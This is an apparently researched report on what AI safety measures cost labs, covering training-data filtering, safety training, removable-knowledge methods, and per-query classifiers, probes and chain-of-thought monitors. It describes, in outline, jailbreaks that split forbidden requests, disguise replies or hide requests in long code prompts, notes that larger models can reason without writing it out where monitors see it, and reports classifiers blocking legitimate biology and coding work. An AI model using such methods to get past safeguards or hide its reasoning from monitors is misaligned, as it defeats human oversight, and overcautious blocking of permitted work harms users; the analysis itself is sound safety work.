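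The benefit of filtering is harder to see. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had learned from the full biology datasets. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but the two scored about the same. The comparison mainly tests the effect of halving those datasets, and a model may learn nearly as much from half of a large dataset as from all of it. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, removed almost everything that matched its target.

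Other statements are vaguer. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's text as "filtered for quality and safety" and doesn't mention weapons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 refers to "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) calls the training data general-purpose and lists refusal training and input filters among the model's safeguards.

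Meta counts data filtering among the protections in Muse Spark, a model it released in 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says the model scored 88.4% on WMDP-Bio, level with GPT-5.4, and rates it as probably "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before other safeguards. Meta used the full public test, which is easier than the subset in *Deep Ignorance*, but a score that high means the filter left most of the tested knowledge in place.

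When the *Deep Ignorance* results first came out in August 2025, no developer had published its filtering method, the amount of data it removed or the effect on the model, according to EleutherAI's companion post. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the work, told Fortune (2025) that labs keep their training data secret for competitive reasons and for fear of copyright claims. Outsiders therefore can't tell a thorough filter from a token one, so a lab gains little in reputation by paying for the thorough one.

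### Closed and open weights

A lab that keeps its weights private can filter dangerous material out of its training data without slowing its service or changing its product. It already cleans that data for quality, so the filter adds one more step. But the lab has to decide on the filter early, before it knows how capable the model will be, and it can get similar protection later from a classifier on user traffic, which also covers text the model finds on the web.

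Anthropic seems to have reasoned this way about chemical and biological weapons. An employee who works on misuse has said publicly that removing only directly relevant text had little effect, and that removing enough to matter would probably have made the models much less useful for science. The company relies on classifiers instead. The employee didn't cite the cost of compute as a reason. The employee also gave no figures, so it is hard to know how good a filter Anthropic tried.

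A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on a classifier, so it has to build any lasting protection into the model, either by filtering the training data or by training the model to be harder to tamper with. Users can't switch off data filtering, but they can work around it by supplying the text it removed. O'Brien has since warned that filtering alone isn't enough for open-weight models and worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution.

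Filtering may also take up a larger share of open-weight developers' budgets, because many of them train small models on a great deal of text, and the share is largest for small models. At the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* run, filtering 5.5 trillion tokens would take 28,800 chip-hours and cost $43,000 to $86,000, or 5–12% of the cost of training one 6.9-billion-parameter model. A developer that trained five such models on the same text would reduce that share to 1–2.4%, and one that started from a dataset someone else had filtered would pay almost nothing for filtering.

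## Safety work in each training run

A lab can filter its training text once and use it for several models, but safety training changes the weights of one model, so each new model needs its own. Further training can also undo safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) compared an ordinary chat model with a version that other researchers had trained to reason through hard problems. The ordinary model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of a set of dangerous questions, and the reasoning version to 60.4%. Anyone planning to sell the reasoning version would have had to repeat the safety training.

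Labs may also do safety training more often than they pretrain. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI paid once to filter GPT-4o's training text but paid for safety training with every release.

### What preference training costs

The most familiar kind of safety training teaches a model to give the answers people prefer. The model first learns to imitate sample answers. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. The reward model then scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning (RL).

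*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports how much computing OpenAI used to fine-tune InstructGPT. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations a second for a day. For the largest InstructGPT model, imitation training took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning (RL) took 60, together 1.8% of the pretraining figure. Epoch AI assumes that RL uses 5–20% of a chip's top speed. At that rate, and at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the RL would cost between $11,000 and $87,000 on recent chips.

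Leike's rough guess in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost, is several times higher. The two percentages are shares of different totals, but most of the gap probably comes from paying researchers, engineers and labellers. Since most of this expense doesn't depend on the model's size, its share should fall as models become more expensive, much as the filter's does.

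### How large post-training has become

Post-training now uses a substantial amount of compute relative to pretraining. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used 100,000 chip-hours of RL for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that by the end of 2025 the lab was spending more than 10% of its pretraining cost on post-training. The largest labs seem to have shifted much further toward post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining took 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024, and post-training 5%. For the end of 2026, the estimate is 7% for pretraining and 55% for post-training.

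Training a single model can still take a fairly modest amount of compute. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this figure includes post-training. At pretraining utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million, and more if much of the work is RL.

It is hard to say how much training spending goes to safety, partly because labs don't always train for safety separately. For V3.2, DeepSeek merged its training in reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences into one RL stage to stop each round of training from damaging what the model had learned in the previous one. As a side effect, safety training has no separate cost.

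The cost breakdown of an RL run gives some idea of what safety work adds. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the larger of the two models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Generating the model's attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating its weights for 43.5%, and grading the attempts for 12.7%. If safety tasks made up 5% of such a run and were of average length, they would cost $130,000.

Safety tasks may be much shorter than average, though. Lambert shows figures from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, in which a typical instruction-following task took two minutes and a typical software engineering task took 93. If a tenth of the tasks in a run were two-minute safety conversations and the rest were 93-minute programming jobs, the safety conversations would take about 0.2% of the running time. This time saving disappears if the lab wants to train a model to behave well during long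 programming jobs, because that training requires running long jobs.

#### Training a model to reason about the rules

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in late 2024 for its o-series reasoning models. The lab first puts its safety rules in the prompt and has a model write answers with reasoning that refers to them. A grading model, which is also given the rules, selects the good examples. OpenAI then trains the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall them. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the grading model to score its answers.

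People write the rules but not the example answers, which reduces labelling costs. The lab pays for generating, grading and training each time it makes a new model, but it doesn't have to include a long rulebook in every customer's prompt. This replaces part of a per-query cost with a per-run cost. Some per-query cost remains because the model still uses tokens at inference whenever it reasons about the rules.

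### When safety training makes a model worse

Computing may be the smallest part of the cost. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 safety examples, going through them five times. They tried two sets of examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain has long reasoning that another model wrote. They then asked each trained model 1,000 new harmful questions and tested it on competition mathematics, general mathematics and graduate-level science.

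| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain weakened reasoning less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. Training took ten minutes on eight chips with DirectRefusal and about fifteen with SafeChain, because SafeChain's reasoning is longer. At $3 per chip-hour, the two runs cost $4 and $6. A lab that looked only at its computing bill would think DirectRefusal nearly free, because the bill doesn't include the loss in reasoning ability.

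The losses varied between models. On the science test alone, SafeChain lowered the score of a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by only one point, while a third model, LIMO, lost eight points and became very slightly more harmful. SafeChain's text also came from a DeepSeek-R1 model, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training on familiar-looking text causes smaller losses. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes up the same idea and describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the weights most important for reasoning.

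The experiment probably overstates how much performance a careful lab's model would lose. Both datasets consisted of harmful questions, with no ordinary problems mixed in to maintain the model's other skills. OpenAI had found a partial remedy in 2022. Preference training at first lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests, but mixing pretraining text into the RL recovered most of the loss. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on one test of common sense, though it still trailed in translation and on two reading tests. The figure of 60 petaflop/s-days is for this version, so it already includes the compute used for the remedy.

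Newer methods are also designed to avoid the loss during training. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and applies RL with rewards that a program can check. It is less clear whether any method removes the loss entirely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes earlier work in which blending the weights of different versions of a model worked best, but concludes that a slight loss remained.

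A slight drop in a model's quality can cost a lab more than changing the training method. If the hypothetical lab's model got worse and lost 1% of its sales, the lab would lose a net $10 million to $30 million a year, compared with the $25 million cost of the change.

### When it makes a model better

Preference training spread through the industry without any law requiring it, because customers liked the results. OpenAI's labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that, on some measures, the training improved performance more than a 130-fold increase in pretraining compute would have, but it reports little or no gain on standard language tests.

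On this evidence the alignment tax was negative, because OpenAI spent a few percent more and got a much better product. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* argues more broadly that safety is a capability, much as seat belts and airbags help make a car usable. Its best example is preference training, which began as a safety project and turned out to be what made chatbots good.

Preference training teaches a model to follow instructions, which customers want, and to decline some of them, which the customers who gave them don't want. The InstructGPT paper shows that a model can get better at following instructions without getting better at declining harmful ones. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when OpenAI asked for respectful answers, but much more toxic when OpenAI asked for toxic ones, because it followed instructions better.

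Leike similarly cautions that the comparisons with GPT-3 don't account for content restrictions, which may impose their own tax. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion or Midjourney, and those rivals were more widely used. They differed in other ways too, so the limits may not be the reason. The negative tax on preference training explains why labs pay for training that helps sell their models, but it is weak evidence that they will adopt safety training in general. Labs have been able to add refusal training at little extra cost because it uses the same code, staff and training run as the rest of preference training.

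### Confining dangerous knowledge to removable parts

Some per-run measures change pretraining itself. A lab can leave dangerous text in the training data, steer what the model learns from it into a small set of weights, and delete those weights afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this called selective gradient masking on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, trying to remove the model's knowledge of biology.

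The group reserved a small part of each layer's weights for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. On some of the other articles, the group switched the reserved weights off so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Training on all remaining text updated the whole network as usual. After training, the group set the reserved weights to zero.

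The group measured the damage by how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well. A 5% penalty means the ordinary model would have needed 5% less.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out related subjects as well | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

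The paper gives the last figure as 6% in some places. The filtered models did better than an ordinary one on general knowledge because the training time saved by filtering was used for more general text. A real filter for weapons knowledge would bring little of this benefit, since such text is much rarer than biology is on Wikipedia.

Masking removed the most biology knowledge because it tolerates bad labels. Once the reserved weights have started to specialise, they also store most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. In a separate test, the group tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

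Masking therefore lets a lab pay more per run and less for labels. For the invented lab, masking would cost 5% of training, or $25 million, compared with $4.15 million for the filter. The extra $21 million is worth spending if labels good enough for filtering would cost more than that, or if nobody could produce them. The 38% penalty is a bigger worry, because making up for it through training alone would take about 60% more compute, or $300 million. A lab would be more likely to accept a model that was weaker in medicine. Targeting something narrower than all of biology should do less damage, but Shilov and colleagues tested only small models and no real weapons knowledge.

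#### One run, several models

Confinement looks much cheaper than filtering if a lab wants several versions of a model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes GRAM, the method behind Anthropic's proposed "off switch". The paper compares GRAM with filtering for five versions of an 800-million-parameter model: one with only general knowledge, and four that each added one of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or specialised code. Filtering needed five training runs, while GRAM got similar results with one. At the invented lab's prices, five runs would cost $2.5 billion and one would cost $500 million.

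GRAM worked better than filtering when the group labelled only half of the data. It also moves a little of the cost to inference, because switching on one of the removable modules increases the active weights in the layers that contain them by up to 10%. That cost doesn't apply to customers who don't need the dangerous subject.

A lab that wants only one version gets none of the fivefold saving. Training a model on filtered text and then adding a small set of extra weights for each dangerous subject is simpler than GRAM and did about as well in the main comparison. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that GRAM would "introduce complexity that frontier AI developers may prefer to avoid", and they don't know whether post-training would preserve the separation. That uncertainty could be decisive for a lab that spends more than half its compute on post-training.

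*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method that works on existing models without repeating pretraining. It applies to models made up of many sub-networks, called "experts", only a few of which process each token. REX adds new experts, uses further training to move dangerous knowledge into them, and then deletes them. A light clean-up removes some of the dangerous knowledge left in the rest of the model.

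Deleting the experts from Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model, lowered its score on the WMDP-Bio test by 48.4 points and its general knowledge score by less than three. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the REX model's WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best competing method, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. The test used only ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how the model would hold up against someone who deliberately trained it on dangerous papers. A loss of up to three points in general knowledge would also be noticeable in a product.

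The same principle can apply to behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) attaches two small sets of extra weights to a model during RL. When a detector flags misbehaviour, the resulting training update changes only the set that the developer will later remove. The largest model in the experiments had 8 billion parameters. The method would fit naturally into the RL that labs already do, if they have a detector good enough to catch the bad behaviour.

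### Adversarial training and the rejection of TAR

The simplest kind of adversarial training teaches a model to refuse trick requests that have worked on it, and it only adds examples to training that the lab does anyway. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity directly, so nobody has to find a prompt with the same effect.

Tampering attack resistance (TAR) is a training method for models with published weights. It simulates an attacker who retrains the model on harmful material, and adjusts the weights so that the retraining fails. Each adjustment requires a simulated attack, which consists of training steps. If the attack lasts ten steps, one step of TAR takes at least as much compute as eleven ordinary training steps.

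O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, describing it as compute-intensive and "delicate". Compute wasn't the only reason. Earlier tests had found that TAR struggled against real retraining attacks and made models less fluent and less capable in unrelated subjects. A measure that worked well might have been included even if it needed as much compute. The group also had a substitute that it considered similar to TAR and that needed less compute, which was circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training. And it was choosing methods to compare in a study, not protection for a product.

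A method that needs careful tuning for each model also adds recurring labor costs. If a lab releases three models a year, its engineers have to tune the method three times, and a failed attempt can delay a release. A method that adds examples to an existing dataset needs much less attention.

### When labs absorb the cost and when they cut it

A lab is most likely to accept a per-run cost when the measure fits into training it would do anyway and doesn't lower the scores the lab uses to judge a model. Refusal examples in a large RL run, for example, use little compute and don't need approval as a separate project. Preference training had the further advantage of improving the product.

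Labs are more likely to cut a safety measure if it needs its own training stage or specialist engineers, or if it visibly weakens the model. A measure that added 5% to the cost of pretraining would be hard to overlook, since the lab could spend the same $25 million on improving the model. The InstructGPT paper warned in 2022 that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

Per-run costs are easier to cut than one-off costs because they recur. Once a lab has built a filter, dropping it saves almost nothing. But the lab decides whether to use a training method each time it trains a model, and if it is behind schedule, it can leave the method out of the next model without changing those already on sale. The invented lab, with three models a year, has three chances a year to save $25 million this way. With absorption, a lab that doesn't count its safety examples separately may not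 notice when their share of the training shrinks.

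## Checks on every query

Unlike safety training, a classifier that reads every message costs a lab more as its traffic grows. Anthropic reported that its first such system added 23.7% to inference compute in 2025 and that the 2026 successor adds about 1%. These are the expensive and cheap classifiers in the invented lab's budget, at $474 million and $20 million a year. Most of the reduction came from working out which messages need a check that uses more compute.

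### The first generation

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence that still works when the main model fails to refuse. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of what the system should allow (such as recipes for mustard) and block (such as recipes for mustard gas). It then used Claude to generate many sample prompts and replies of both kinds, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained two classifiers on these samples, one to check users' messages and one to check Claude's replies. When a new kind of attack appears, the company can change the constitution and generate new samples, without paying people to label thousands of examples.

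An early prototype withstood two months of attacks by outside testers, but it refused too many harmless questions and used too much compute to be practical. The improved version, which had the 23.7% overhead, cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic measured this on only 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to about 19 conversations and could be due to chance.

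The overhead was high because the classifiers were language models themselves. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to inference costs. They also tested classifiers that cost roughly 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much as the main model, but simply switching to a smaller classifier reduces accuracy.

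### Reading the reply in context

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the first generation of classifiers. One splits a forbidden request into several harmless-looking pieces. The other gets the model to disguise its reply so that it looks harmless to a classifier that checks the reply without the question. Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expected attackers to find methods that reduced performance less.

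The group therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads each reply alongside the conversation that led to it, a batch of tokens at a time as the model writes. It costs 50% more to run than the first-generation pair because it uses a Haiku-sized model to read the replies instead of a smaller one. That would raise the overhead from 23.7% to about 36%.

Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions from each system, and the group counted a jailbreak as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five. They found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about four on the new system, so the count alone is weak evidence of an improvement. But the only jailbreak that worked on all eight questions on the new system took 100 hours to find, while the four that did so on the old system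 took an average of 27 hours each.

### Saving the expensive check for suspicious cases

The next step was a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. The cheap classifier can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm leads to a second check and not to a refusal. The cost per exchange is:

*cost of cascade = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage*

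Anthropic's first-stage classifier cost about a third as much per exchange as the second stage, which handled about 10% of traffic. If the second stage cost 1 unit per exchange, the cascade cost about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units on average, and the first stage accounted for about 77% of that.

On this arithmetic, the cascade is 2.3 times cheaper than running the better classifier on everything. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger saving, 5.4 times compared with the earlier exchange classifier, because they also moved to newer models and made the software more efficient. Those changes alone made the second-stage classifier three times cheaper, so they saved more than the cascade did.

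Once the cascade was in place, the lab could save little by escalating fewer exchanges. Escalating none would save only 23% of the remaining cost, while halving the cost of the first stage would save 38%.

### Why a probe is nearly free

A probe can replace the first-stage classifier at almost no cost. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model computes the activations anyway, so the lab pays only for the probe's own arithmetic.

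In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters reads 4,096 numbers from each of 46 layers, or about 188,000 numbers per token. It does one multiplication and one addition for each number, so it uses about 377,000 FLOP per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion FLOP per token, which is 21,000 times as much. The main model uses about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than 0.001% to its compute.

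In Anthropic's final system, a probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. If the probe's compute is counted as zero, the cascade formula gives 0.055 units, about an eighth of the previous 0.43, which agrees with the roughly eightfold saving Anthropic reports. The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier on its own.

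When training the probe, the group averaged scores over 16 tokens because a single odd token can produce a high score. Each label covered a whole conversation, even though a harmful conversation may begin innocently. The group gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so that it wouldn't learn to treat innocent openings as suspicious.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers, the probe did better than the cascade's old first-stage classifier and almost as well as the Haiku one. However, it flagged harmless science questions more often, which would be a serious fault if the probe alone made the final decision. The final decision combines the scores of the probe and the classifier, which tend to make different mistakes.

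Replacing a separate classifier with a probe lowers the per-query cost but adds a small cost for each training run, because a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, whereas a classifier can protect several models.

| System | Compute relative to first generation | Overhead, if the first generation's is 23.7% | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
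|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 23.7% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 36% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 6.6% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the final overhead as roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". That percentage depends on the main model, because the second-stage classifier doesn't get cheaper when the main model does. With a model that cost a fifth as much to serve, the same system would add about 5%. The system also covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a lab that added more subjects would probably send more traffic to the second stage.

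The fall in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic's figure of 87% suggests. That figure compares 0.38% for the first-generation design with 0.05% for the new one. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the first-generation design again for their comparison, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a system assesses real traffic without acting on it. The jailbreak rate in the last row is also uncertain because it rests on a single serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts.

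### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has tried probes on a harder task, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which look very much like requests from programmers and security staff (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Checking every request with a model as capable as the main one could double the cost of serving the main model. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

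They also built a cascade in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it passed on about 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues say a cascade that beats Flash costs about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. By the formula above, passing on 8% of prompts would cost about a twelfth as much if those prompts were of average length. The two figures may describe different settings of the cascade, or the prompts it passed on may have been shorter than average.

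Long inputs caused the most trouble. The group hid harmful requests in prompts filled with code that came close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. It also tested attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise their purpose.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6% | 0.7% | 21% |
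| Simple probe that averages over all tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 88% | 0% | 43% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1% | 1.2% | 36% |
| Google's selected probe, trained on short prompts | 3% | 1.2% | 42% |

The simple probe failed because a harmful sentence barely changes an average over a million tokens. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but it needed long examples to do this well, and training on them cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory. The selected probe avoids this expense by averaging over ten tokens at a time and using the highest average. A more extreme version, which used only the highest-scoring tokens, missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

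No such remedy worked against the disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A cascade's better classifier protects it only partly, since an attacker who gets the probe to score a prompt as clearly harmless never faces the second stage. Anthropic's system resisted attacks much better, but the results aren't directly comparable. Google's probes check only the prompt, while Anthropic's also check the reply, where a disguised request may be easier to recognise.

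False alarms are also a problem. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 14 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's system, although the group had deliberately chosen test prompts unlike the training ones. The group had already weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when setting each probe's threshold, because real attacks are very rare. Despite these weaknesses, Google has put probes based on this work into the public versions of Gemini.

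### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

OpenAI has been willing to use much more compute per query. Its Safety Reasoner is a reasoning model that is given a written policy and works out whether a piece of content breaks it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced open versions of the tool, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches, adding up to 19% to the compute used for everything else. OpenAI doesn't define "total compute", but it most likely means inference for the newly launched product.

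For this money, OpenAI gets a check it can change quickly. An ordinary classifier learns a policy indirectly from thousands of labelled examples, so a new policy means new labels and more training. With Safety Reasoner, staff can edit the policy's text instead. OpenAI thus pays more per query to avoid paying for labelling and training whenever the policy changes, whereas its deliberative alignment moves costs from each query to each training run.

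Extra reasoning doesn't guarantee a better judgement. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test of whether models could apply several policies to the same text and get every one right. Safety Reasoner did so 52% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 43%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform the open version of Safety Reasoner. Safety Reasoner is therefore most useful when a risk is new and nobody has collected labels for it.

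This fits the way OpenAI uses it. The company often launches with strict policies and a lot of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns which risks are real. A lab that relaxes its checks after launch pays the headline percentage only briefly. Suppose the invented lab sells a model for four months, and its checks add 19% to its serving bill in the first month and 3% in each later month. The checks would cost about $47 million, compared with $127 million if they stayed at 19% throughout.

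OpenAI also limits the cost with cascades. In biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out messages on the subject, and Safety Reasoner examines only those. This first stage detects a topic, whereas Anthropic's detects signs of harm. A topic is easier to recognise, but a lab whose customers are mostly biologists would save little, because most of their messages would go on to the expensive check.

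### Waiting time and scarce chips

A check can also make users wait. A probe adds almost no delay, because it produces its score while the main model is writing. A small separate classifier can read the prompt while the main model does, but it has to lag slightly behind when it checks the reply. A cascade delays only the exchanges it escalates. If the second check took half a second and the system escalated 5.5% of exchanges, the average delay would be less than 0.03 seconds.

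Reasoning takes longer, so OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously. The user gets the reply at once, and the company steps in later if the check finds a problem. This keeps the product fast but may let a harmful reply through, so it is better suited to catching people who repeatedly misuse a service than to blocking a single dangerous answer.

When a lab can't get more chips, it pays for compute-intensive checks by serving fewer customers:

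*share of queries still served = 1 ÷ (1 + overhead)*

This is why the classifier with a 23.7% overhead would displace about 19% of the hypothetical lab's exchanges, while the one with the lower overhead would displace only about 1%. The exchange classifier used alone, with a 36% overhead, would displace 26%.

Labs run short of capacity when they launch popular models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for it separately until it had enough capacity. If the company had needed a fifth of its chips for classifiers, it would have had to ration the model even more tightly. Cunningham and colleagues say that compute overhead and refusal rates made the first generation of classifiers less practical to deploy. The saving in compute therefore also let any lab with customers waiting sell more.

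### When a cheap check blocks too much

A classifier can be cheap to run and still interrupt a lot of legitimate work, because lower running costs don't make it better at telling a virologist from a terrorist. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic set them to be cautious, and at launch they intervened in just under 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier system's 0.05% refusal rate, because a session can contain many queries and the new classifiers block far more subjects.

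Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the caution as a "safety margin". The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach anything dangerous. After outside researchers found a way around the cybersecurity checks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. For a lab that sells mainly to programmers, those extra false alarms could matter more than the compute.

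Anthropic reduces the damage by sending most blocked requests to a less capable model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. The user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. But the switching interfered with tests by outside organisations, several of which couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on *ProgramBench*, an extreme case. A customer comparing models on such a test might choose a competitor's model.

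The block on biology was the broadest, and at first nearly all biology queries went to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Over the following weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model in August, so Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional drug development.

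Anthropic accepted more false alarms so that it could release earlier, then had staff work on reducing them. In the month before launch, it had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. Once a classifier takes only 1% of inference compute, this labour and the lost sales can easily cost more than the compute.

If false alarms affected customers who bring in 5% of the invented lab's sales, it would lose $15 million of revenue if a tenth of that business went elsewhere and $37.5 million if a quarter did. Halving the cheap classifier's compute would save only $10 million, so this lab would do better to improve the classifier's accuracy.

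### Paying for reasoning that others can read

Labs mostly use classifiers and probes to detect users who want to misuse a model. They may also want to know whether the model itself is cheating or deceiving people. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and another model can check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. The check works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

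OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour. OpenAI tested it with 13 evaluations. In one type, the researchers changed something in the task, such as adding a hint, and checked whether the monitor could tell from the reasoning that the change had affected the answer. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor.

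Larger models seem harder to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can work out more of a problem without putting it into words. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to a hundredfold, gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning and compared them at equal ability. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more inference compute.

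OpenAI calls this cost a "monitorability tax". The post uses the term both for the extra compute a lab needs to keep ability equal and for the loss of ability if its compute budget is fixed. In the second case, the model is slightly weaker than what the lab would get by letting the large model reason for longer.

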